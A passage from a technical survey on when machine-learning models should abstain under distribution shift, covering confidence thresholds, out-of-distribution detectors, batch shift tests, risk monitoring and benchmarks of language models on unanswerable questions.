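A model should abstain when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining, a rule that *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If the penalty for sending a case to a doctor is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model should always answer if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty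 for an error.

Sawarni and colleagues extend the idea to decisions about whether to treat a patient. Abstaining is scored as the expected outcome of a coin flip between treating and not treating, plus a small bonus. The better option beats the coin flip by half the difference between the two expected outcomes, so abstaining is better when that half is smaller than the bonus.

In Chow's rule, *p* is the true probability of being right, which may differ from the model's confidence. Under covariate shift, the true probability for each input stays the same, and so does the right decision, but the model's confidence may be badly wrong on inputs that were rare in training. Under label shift, the right decision can change. In the influenza example, the probability that a coughing patient had the disease rose from 50% to 79% in the epidemic. If abstaining costs 0.3, the threshold is 70%, so the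 model should abstain on coughing patients before the epidemic and predict influenza during it, but a model that still estimated the probability at 50% would keep abstaining.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of pricing the moment when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. They let the user choose a target for the selective risk instead, along with a small probability δ of missing it. Their algorithm searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

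1. Sort *m* labelled held-out examples by the model's confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the middle example as the threshold. Count the *n* examples that the model would answer and the *e* errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound *b* on the selective risk.
4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for *k* steps in total, where *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up.

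The bound is the value of *b* that solves

sum over *j* from 0 to *e* of (*n* choose *j*) × *b*ʲ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/*k*

The left side is the probability of *e* or fewer errors in *n* answers if the selective risk is *b*. Dividing δ by *k* corrects for trying *k* thresholds. For a single threshold fixed in advance, with δ = 5%, 300 answers without an error give a bound of 1%, while Hoeffding's inequality would give 7%.

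The formula needs i.i.d. data because it treats the *n* answered examples as independent draws from the inputs the model will answer in use. This holds if the held-out examples are independent draws from the target distribution, since the examples that pass the threshold are then independent draws from the target inputs that pass it. If the held-out examples come from a different distribution, *b* limits the selective risk only on that distribution, however many examples there are.

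The method works with any confidence score, but if the score poorly separates right answers from wrong ones, the model may answer few inputs, or the method may fail to reach the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 93.5% accurate network. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ = 0.1%.

| Target | Selective risk on test images | Answer rate on test images |
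|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The selective risk stayed below every target, but the published bounds are lower than the ones the formula gives. For the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors in 3,900 answers on the images used to choose the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%, but solving the equation with *k* = 13 gives about 1.5%. The test results are good evidence of a low error rate, but the data do not support 99.9% certainty that it is below 1%.

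*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial calculation to test whether a threshold meets its target, and demonstrates the test on ImageNet with a 15% target and 90% certainty.

### Two ways a threshold fails after a shift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses a confidence threshold of 90%. Of 10,000 source inputs, it answers 7,000 and gets 140 wrong, a selective risk of 2%. After a shift, with the same threshold, it answers 5,000 of 10,000 target inputs and gets 600 wrong, a selective risk of 12%. Someone without labels would see only that the model abstains more often, which might look like appropriate caution, even though wrong answers have more than quadrupled.

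This can happen for two reasons. The confidence ranking may still separate right answers from wrong ones, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. Alternatively, the ranking may no longer separate them. The table shows an invented example of each, with the same 10,000 target inputs and confidences.

| Confidence | Target inputs | Errors if the ranking still works | Errors if the ranking has failed |
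|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2,500 | 50 (2%) | 300 (12%) |
| 90% to 99% | 2,500 | 550 (22%) | 300 (12%) |
| Below 90% | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | 600 (12%) |

If the ranking still works, raising the threshold to 99% brings the selective risk back to 2%, but the model then answers only a quarter of the inputs. If the ranking has failed, answers at every confidence level are wrong equally often, so no threshold helps. The model then needs a different confidence score or more training.

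The confidences are identical in the two cases, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish them, but a modest number of target labels at different confidence levels could. Recalibration that keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, such as temperature scaling with two classes, can correct a misplaced threshold but not a failed ranking.

### Questions from mixed sources

A confidence ranking can also fail when inputs come from several sources, even if it works within each one. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the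 dataset.

At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% on unfamiliar ones. With a single confidence threshold, it therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones. To keep 80% of its answers right on a mix of the two, it could answer only 48.2% of the questions.

Kamath and colleagues improved abstention by training a second, simple model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. This second model used BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on SQuAD questions and a sample from a third dataset, so its training data included some unfamiliar questions but none from the dataset used in the test.

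| Method | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own confidence, after also training BERT on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

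The second model had almost no advantage when all the questions came from one source, which supports the explanation that mixing sources had damaged the ranking. Passage length was one of the model's most useful inputs, probably because length differs between datasets and so helps identify the source. The gain was largest when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar one. None of the datasets helped much with questions that require combining several facts.

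The scoring was also strict. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers marked wrong in one pair of datasets, and 62 were acceptable answers in a different form. The study used BERT, which is long out of date, but deployed systems still receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

### The acceptance rule as a likelihood-ratio test

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask what the best possible ranking would be. They treat each decision to answer as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the model is right and that it is wrong. Let *p*_c(*x*) be the density of input *x* among the inputs that the model gets right, and *p*_w(*x*) its density among those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from 1933, implies that the best rule is

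answer if *p*_c(*x*) / *p*_w(*x*) ≥ γ

where γ sets how strict the rule is. Among all rules that turn away the same share of right answers, this one lets through the fewest wrong ones.

The result agrees with Chow's rule. If the model's overall accuracy is *a*, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the model is right on *x* = *a* × *p*_c(*x*) / (*a* × *p*_c(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × *p*_w(*x*))

which rises with the ratio. Ranking inputs by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by the true probability of a right answer, and the model's top probability gives the best ranking if it equals that true probability on every input.

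Since it often does not, Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from the training data. They run the model on labelled training examples and separate those it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. For a new input, they compare its distances to the nearest examples in each group, using the network's internal features:

distance score = log(distance to wrongly classified examples / distance to correctly classified examples)

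An input at distance 6 from the wrongly classified examples and 2 from the correctly classified ones scores log 3, or about 1.1. An input at distance 5 from both scores zero. Heng and Soh add this score to the gap between the network's two highest logits (the class scores before the softmax), weighted so that neither dominates. Temperature scaling divides all the logit gaps by the same number, so it does not change their order.

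They evaluate each ranking by its average selective risk over all answer rates. The table gives this average, in per cent, for CLIP on ImageNet and on mixtures of ImageNet with shifted images. The last column is the mean over seven test sets.

| Ranking | ImageNet | With sketches | With corrupted images | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 9.1 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 10.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
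| Gap between the two highest scores | 4.8 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Distance score | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 5.9 |
| Distance score and gap combined | 4.0 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 5.0 |

Plain distance from the training data, a common score for spotting unfamiliar inputs, ranked answers worse than the top probability. Distance became useful once it compared right and wrong examples. Switching from the top probability to the gap produced most of the improvement, and adding distance reduced the average selective risk by a further 0.7 points. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination lowered it only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

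The rule is optimal only if it uses the densities of the data seen in deployment. Heng and Soh estimate these densities from training examples, which may not represent that data after a shift. Their measure also covers every possible threshold, so it shows how well a score ranks answers, but not whether a threshold chosen on source data would keep the same selective risk after a shift.

### A video model shown a third of the frames

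Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a fixed confidence threshold for abstaining under a shift. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by then, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. To create the shift, Ortiz first gave the model up to 18 frames of each video, then only six.

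| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Answer rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's confidence by about three points and raised its error rate by about four. Many of the questions were apparently still answerable from the remaining six frames. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, but its accuracy also fell only slightly. The threshold worked as intended, since the model abstained more often and its selective risk stayed the same.

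Other results in the study are less reassuring. On questions about what a scene contains, the model answered 81% of the time in both conditions, but its selective risk rose from 7% to 14%. This rise amounts to only about five more errors, and lower risk on questions about causes and the order of events offset it in the average. Ortiz also measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave the answer letters. When the model saw six frames from the first half of each video, accuracy by this method fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

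### Questions that have no answer

A language model can also abstain in words, by saying that it does not know or asking for missing information. This matters most for questions that nobody could answer as asked. Kamath and colleagues found that confidence thresholds identified such questions poorly, because unanswerable questions can look just like answerable ones.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six kinds:

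- questions with no known answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions whose background lacks a necessary detail
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear

One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers made the mathematics and science questions by deleting information needed to solve standard benchmark problems. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

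That share ranged from nearly all on one dataset of unknown facts to almost none on a medical dataset with missing patient details. It was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. They abstained less even on mathematics. Giving one of them more time to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

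The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well out of date.

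### Scoring that rewards guessing

One explanation for this behaviour is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint, made the argument, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed it in *Nature*. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, guessing pays only when

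*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

This is Chow's rule again. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces some false statements even when all the training text is true. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. Later training could teach the model to abstain when asked about such facts, but developers who select models by accuracy have little reason to do this.

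One test of the effect of scoring used 4,326 short factual questions and a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table is calculated from the published scores from that test.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer rate | Selective risk | Accuracy with check | Answer rate with check | Selective risk with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
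| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 99% | 28% | 61% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 93% | 47% | 42% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 96% | 49% | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 67% | 45% | 34% | 54% | 37% |

The check lowered every model's selective risk but also its accuracy, so the models would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

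The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that penalizing errors is not a new idea. Kalai and colleagues agree, and present the stated scoring rule as their addition. They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be, so questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

More seriously, the experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful change, but not that such scores caused the models to guess. The best evidence for this causal link comes from AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of one family of open models and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

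Stating the penalty did not fully solve the problem either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more, but without the check their average scores were still negative, worse than if they had never answered, because they overestimated their chances of being right.

Some later models also guess often. According to Live in the Future, a secondary source, GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 with 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining, so it was wrong on more than a third of the whole test. A confidence threshold would not necessarily help with its successors. In the buried-evidence test described earlier, GPT-5.6-sol was so confident in nearly every answer that a 90% threshold would have let through almost all of its errors.

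## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and shifted batches

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, and models often make such errors on inputs unlike any in their training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the source distribution would never or very rarely produce, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Developers can add a separate detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is, and have the model abstain when the score is too high.

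Deciding whether a model should make a prediction for one input is different from deciding whether to keep trusting it on a stream of inputs. A hospital with a new scanner can compare hundreds of new scans with old ones, and a change too slight to notice in a single scan may be obvious in the batch.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs on which this score is low. It also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The score still worked fairly well,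 because the classifier was more confident on a random digit than on a random noise image about 90% of the time.

The softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores and discards their overall level. The energy score keeps that level:

energy = −log(sum over classes *k* of exp(*z*ₖ))

where *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*. Scores of 12, 4 and 3 give a confidence of 99.95%, and so do scores of 6, −2 and −3, but the energies are −12 and −6. Source inputs tend to have large scores and therefore low energy, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. In an example from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had confidences of 100% and 99% but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

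Liu and colleagues tested confidence and energy on six sets of foreign images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. On average, the confidence threshold accepted 51% of the foreign images and the energy threshold accepted 33%. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of source examples, so energy indicates how common an input is. But adding the same number to all of an input's class scores changes its energy without changing the training loss. The loss alone therefore does not determine the energy, and the score's usefulness depends on how the particular network behaves.

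### Distances from the training data

Other detectors use a network's internal features, usually those just before the final layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with its own mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. They measure the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

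score = smallest value over classes *c* of (*f*(*x*) − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ*c*)

where *f*(*x*) is the list of features. The matrix makes a displacement count for more in a direction in which training examples hardly vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a displacement of 3 adds 9 to the score in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by showing that normal distributions with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not normally distributed. In one test, they set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures and counted how many pictures of house numbers it caught. The detector based on confidence caught 32%, and the one based on the plain distance caught 55%. The distance detector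 caught 96% when they combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each input before scoring it. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, object that combining the layers requires examples of abnormal inputs, which developers may not have. But Lee and colleagues report that tuning on source data alone preserves the method's performance.

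*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does not assume a normal distribution. Its method scales each feature list to length 1 and uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example as the score. If the three nearest examples are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the score with *k* = 3 is 0.4. A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example.

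### Density models that prefer foreign images

A more direct approach is to model the inputs' probability density and flag inputs where it is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images then averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Bits per dimension is −log₂ of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the density of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Two other kinds of density model had the same fault, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

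A simple distribution can behave in the same way. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0, which stands for mid-grey, and standard deviation 1. Then

log density = constant − ½ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

The sum of squares for a source image is close to 3,072 and rarely differs from it by more than 200. A foreign image whose values vary half as much has a sum near 768, so its log density is about 1,150 higher, even though the source would practically never produce it. Density is highest for a uniform grey image, but so few possible images are close to uniform grey that their total probability is almost zero.

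Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Using an approximate calculation, they predicted that a simplified version of Glow would assign higher density to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images, whatever weights it learned. Lowering the contrast of images also raised their density, as expected if less variation leads to higher density.

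### Benchmark results

Researchers commonly report two measures of detection. The AUROC, used earlier for the sepsis models, here measures how well a score separates OOD inputs from source inputs. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of source inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', reverse these roles and report the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of source inputs, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A developer with only source data can choose a threshold that gives a particular false-alarm rate, but would need OOD inputs to choose one that gives a particular detection rate.

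In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 15 existing detection scores on four ImageNet classifiers with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Some of the unfamiliar images closely resembled ImageNet categories and others, such as textures, did not. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the false-positive rate at 95% detection, averaged over the two groups. GEN is a generalized entropy calculated from the class probabilities, and SCALE rescales the network's internal activations before scoring.

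| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81, 59% | 0.87, 47% | 0.80, 67% | 0.82, 60% |
| Energy | 0.83, 53% | 0.92, 38% | 0.71, 89% | 0.77, 79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81, 53% | 0.90, 35% | 0.82, 51% | 0.80, 53% |
| GEN | 0.83, 50% | 0.93, 32% | 0.84, 52% | 0.85, 48% |
| SCALE | 0.89, 38% | 0.91, 41% | 0.67, 90% | 0.71, 86% |

The ranking of methods depends on the network. Energy and SCALE beat plain confidence on the two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) but did worse on the two transformers. The nearest-neighbour method varied less, but it has to store and search the features of all 1.28 million training images. Even the method with the lowest false-positive rate in the table flags about a third of ordinary images.

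Gursoy and Mansard also tested images they had altered slightly so the classifier would mislabel them. The best average AUROC on any network was 0.72, from their own method, which combines three scores. They acknowledge that an attacker who targets the detector itself can defeat it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of flagged inputs that are OOD does. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD, and that a detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, or 16%, are OOD.

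That detector is much better than those in the table. With GEN's false-positive rate of 50% on ResNet-50, fewer than 2% of flagged inputs would be OOD, and the model would abstain on about half of its inputs. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 68% of the inputs flagged by the better detector would be OOD. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of how common OOD inputs are before choosing a threshold, and benchmarks do not provide one.

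### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs may do little to prevent errors. Abstaining is clearly right when an input belongs to none of the model's classes, but the model may handle other unfamiliar inputs well. Suppose a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model is right on 80% of those and 90% of the rest. Abstaining on every unfamiliar input would lower the error rate on the inputs it answers only from 11% to 10%. For every 100 inputs, abstaining would prevent two errors but also withhold eight right answers, and nine errors on familiar inputs would remain.

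Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, found mismatches in both directions in intensive care records. They trained models on data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. One collection of records came from a single hospital in Boston and the other from many American hospitals. The two collections hardly overlapped when plotted, so almost every patient in one was unfamiliar to a model trained on the other, but the models still predicted deaths well across both.

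Emergency admissions in Boston had the opposite problem. When the researchers left these patients out of training, the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at recognising them as new. Yet the models' AUROC for predicting death was 0.71 to 0.74 in this group, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients in general. A hospital relying on the scores would have had little warning that the predictions for these patients were poor.

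Ulmer and colleagues also simulated recording errors by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by between 10 and 10,000. Most of the neural networks' scores got worse at detecting the error as it grew, and ended up well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has one feature, halves its value to get a score, and converts that score to a probability. A value of 2 gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. Multiplying the feature by 1,000 gives a score of 1,000 and a probability of almost 100%, so the error makes the model more certain. Two methods that modelled the inputs instead of the outcome detected these errors but failed to recognise most of the new patient groups. The networks were small and the study is now old, but the same thing can happen in any classifier whose scores keep growing beyond the range of its training data.

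A method can also rank its answers well for abstention but be no better than chance at detecting OOD inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 methods on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, SubEnsemble ranked answers about as well as a plain network, but its AUROC for detecting OOD images was 0.50, against at least 0.87 for the plain network. On ImageNet, temperature scaling improved detection but made the ranking worse. The benchmark uses total uncertainty for ranking but only uncertainty due to lack of knowledge for detection, which explains some of the difference.

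### What source data cannot teach

Better scores cannot solve the problem in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings. A task is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector for every distribution in a stated class. Suppose a training set of dog photographs contains no picture of a certain rare breed. The breed might belong to the source distribution and be missing by chance, or the source might never produce it. The training photographs can be identical in both cases, so no algorithm that sees only those photographs can decide correctly in both.

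Overlap between the distributions imposes a separate limit, even on a detector that knows both of them exactly. Whatever region of inputs it flags,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

by the definition of that distance. Detecting 95% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms therefore requires a distance of at least 0.9.

Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one sample size must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, in which harder problems may need more data. In several cases, detection is impossible under the uniform requirement but possible under the weaker, non-uniform one. But developers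 who don't know how hard their problem is won't know how much data they need.

Unlabelled inputs from deployment can supply some of the missing information. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, assume that these are a mixture of source and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled source data, and average the gradients of its loss, which show how each example would change the weights in further training.
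2. Calculate the gradient for each unlabelled input, treating the model's prediction as the label, and subtract the source average.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, and select the inputs that lie far out along it.
4. Train a detector to separate the selected inputs from the source data.

Du and colleagues prove limits on the error rates of the selection and of the final detector, under conditions on the loss and on how far the mixture differs from the source. On CIFAR-100, with a threshold that accepted 95% of source images, the method wrongly accepted 1.9% of OOD images, compared with 7.8% for an earlier method that also used unlabelled data and about 46% for a nearest-neighbour method that used only source data. The guarantee covers OOD inputs like those in the unlabelled mixture, so the detector could still miss a new kind of input.

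### Testing a batch for shift

A batch is easier to judge than a single case, as Ulmer and colleagues' patient groups illustrate. The researchers compared each group with the remaining training patients, one feature at a time, using a standard test for a difference in means. In some groups, many features differed significantly even though the individual patients were hard to tell apart from the others.

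Averaging scores over a batch can reveal a shift that is hard to detect from single inputs. Suppose a score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a shift raises its mean by 0.2. The AUROC for single inputs is then 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. But the average score of *n* new inputs has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. If the source mean is known accurately, a test of this average with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift 80% of the time with about 200 inputs, and almost always with 1,000.

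This is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from one distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also detect changes that leave the mean alone. It finds the value at which the share of source scores below it differs most from the share of new scores below it, and raises an alarm if

largest difference > √(ln(2/α) / 2) × √((*n* + *m*) / (*nm*))

where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples and α is the false-alarm rate. With α = 5%, the threshold is about 19 percentage points for two samples of 100 and 6 points for two samples of 1,000.

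Raw images have too many pixel values to test one by one, so testers usually reduce each input to a few numbers first. In 2019, Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared several ways to do this and found that the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. With ten classes, a tester can test each class's probability at a 0.5% significance level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Under label shift, the predicted labels alone can be enough to detect the change, since testers can estimate the class frequencies from them if the model's confusion matrix is invertible.

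Testing the outputs avoids flagging changes that don't affect the model's predictions, such as a mark in the corner of every scan. But a significant result is only weak evidence of harm. With a million inputs in each sample, the threshold for significance falls to 0.2 percentage points, and the test will detect shifts far too small to matter. It can also miss a serious change, such as a swap of two labels' meanings.

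Hofman and colleagues illustrate another signal, the model's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, on a synthetic stream of loan applications. Their model, a set of ten decision trees, learned from each case after predicting it. When the applicants abruptly changed from older people with high salaries to younger people with lower ones, this uncertainty jumped, then fell again as the model learned. They report no alarm rates, and the model needed the correct label after every prediction.

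### Alarms only for harmful shifts

If some labels arrive during deployment, a monitor can test the error rate directly. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed such tests in 2022. The tests raise an alarm only when a lower bound on the target risk exceeds an upper bound on the source risk by more than a chosen tolerance. Shifts that raise the risk by no more than the tolerance rarely cause an alarm, even when the shifts are obvious.

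Suppose a hospital's model was wrong on 8% of 10,000 source cases, and the hospital will accept a rise in risk of up to five percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the source risk is below 9.4% with 97.5% confidence, so an alarm requires evidence that the target risk is above 14.4%. If the error rate on new cases is 20%, a single check planned in advance needs about 580 labelled cases to show that the target risk exceeds 14.4% with the same confidence.

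Hospitals want to check more than once, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that tests each week's cases separately with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use limits that hold at all times together. A simple way to construct such limits is to give the *k*-th check a fraction 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the total false-alarm rate, because these fractions never add up to more than one, however long the monitoring lasts. With these limits, a hospital that checks after every 100 labels would need about 1,500 labelled cases to raise the alarm instead of 580. Sharper inequalities than Hoeffding's would reduce both numbers.

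Without labels, a tester can only look for signs that the model may be unreliable. In 2023, Tom Ginsberg and colleagues proposed training additional classifiers to agree with the model on its training data and disagree with it on the new batch, much like the critic that Rosenfeld and Garg used to bound the target error. These classifiers can disagree much more on inputs whose labels the training data don't determine than on inputs near the training data. To set the alarm level, the tester repeats the procedure on held-out source batches of the same size. If, for example, the classifiers disagree with the model on more than 12% of inputs in only one source batch out of 20, a disagreement rate of 30% on the new batch would raise an alarm.

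Such an alarm means that other answers would fit the training data equally well, but the model's own answers may still be right. Like other tests without labels, this one would miss a change in a hospital's definition of sepsis if its patients stayed the same.

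## Guarantees for abstention when test inputs may be arbitrary

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's error rate, but it usually offers no guaranteed limit on how many errors remain. Theorists have proved such limits for arbitrary target inputs, including those an adversary picks. Such limits require assumptions, in this case that one fixed rule labels both the source and target inputs and that the rule belongs to a class the developer specifies in advance. This setting is an extreme form of covariate shift because the source and target distributions need not overlap. Even under these assumptions, a model that must answer every input can be wrong about most of them, but allowing it to abstain can keep its errors rare.

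### A threshold or an interval

Suppose researchers have tested a drug at many doses between 0 and 1 gram, and it worked at every tested dose from 0.5 grams up. If the true rule is a threshold, the drug works at every dose above some cut-off, so it must also work above 1 gram. If the true rule is an interval, the drug may stop working at some higher dose, and any upper limit from 1 gram upwards fits the data equally well.

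Suppose that 30% of the target doses are above 1 gram and the rest are distributed like the tested ones. A learner that assumes the successful doses form an interval, and must make a prediction for every dose, has to guess the interval's upper limit. If it predicts success at all the high doses and the true limit is 1 gram, it is wrong on 30% of inputs. The guess with the smallest worst-case error puts the limit at the median of the high doses, and its error rate can still reach 15%. More tests below 1 gram would not help. A learner that may abstain can do so on every dose above 1 gram and make almost no errors.

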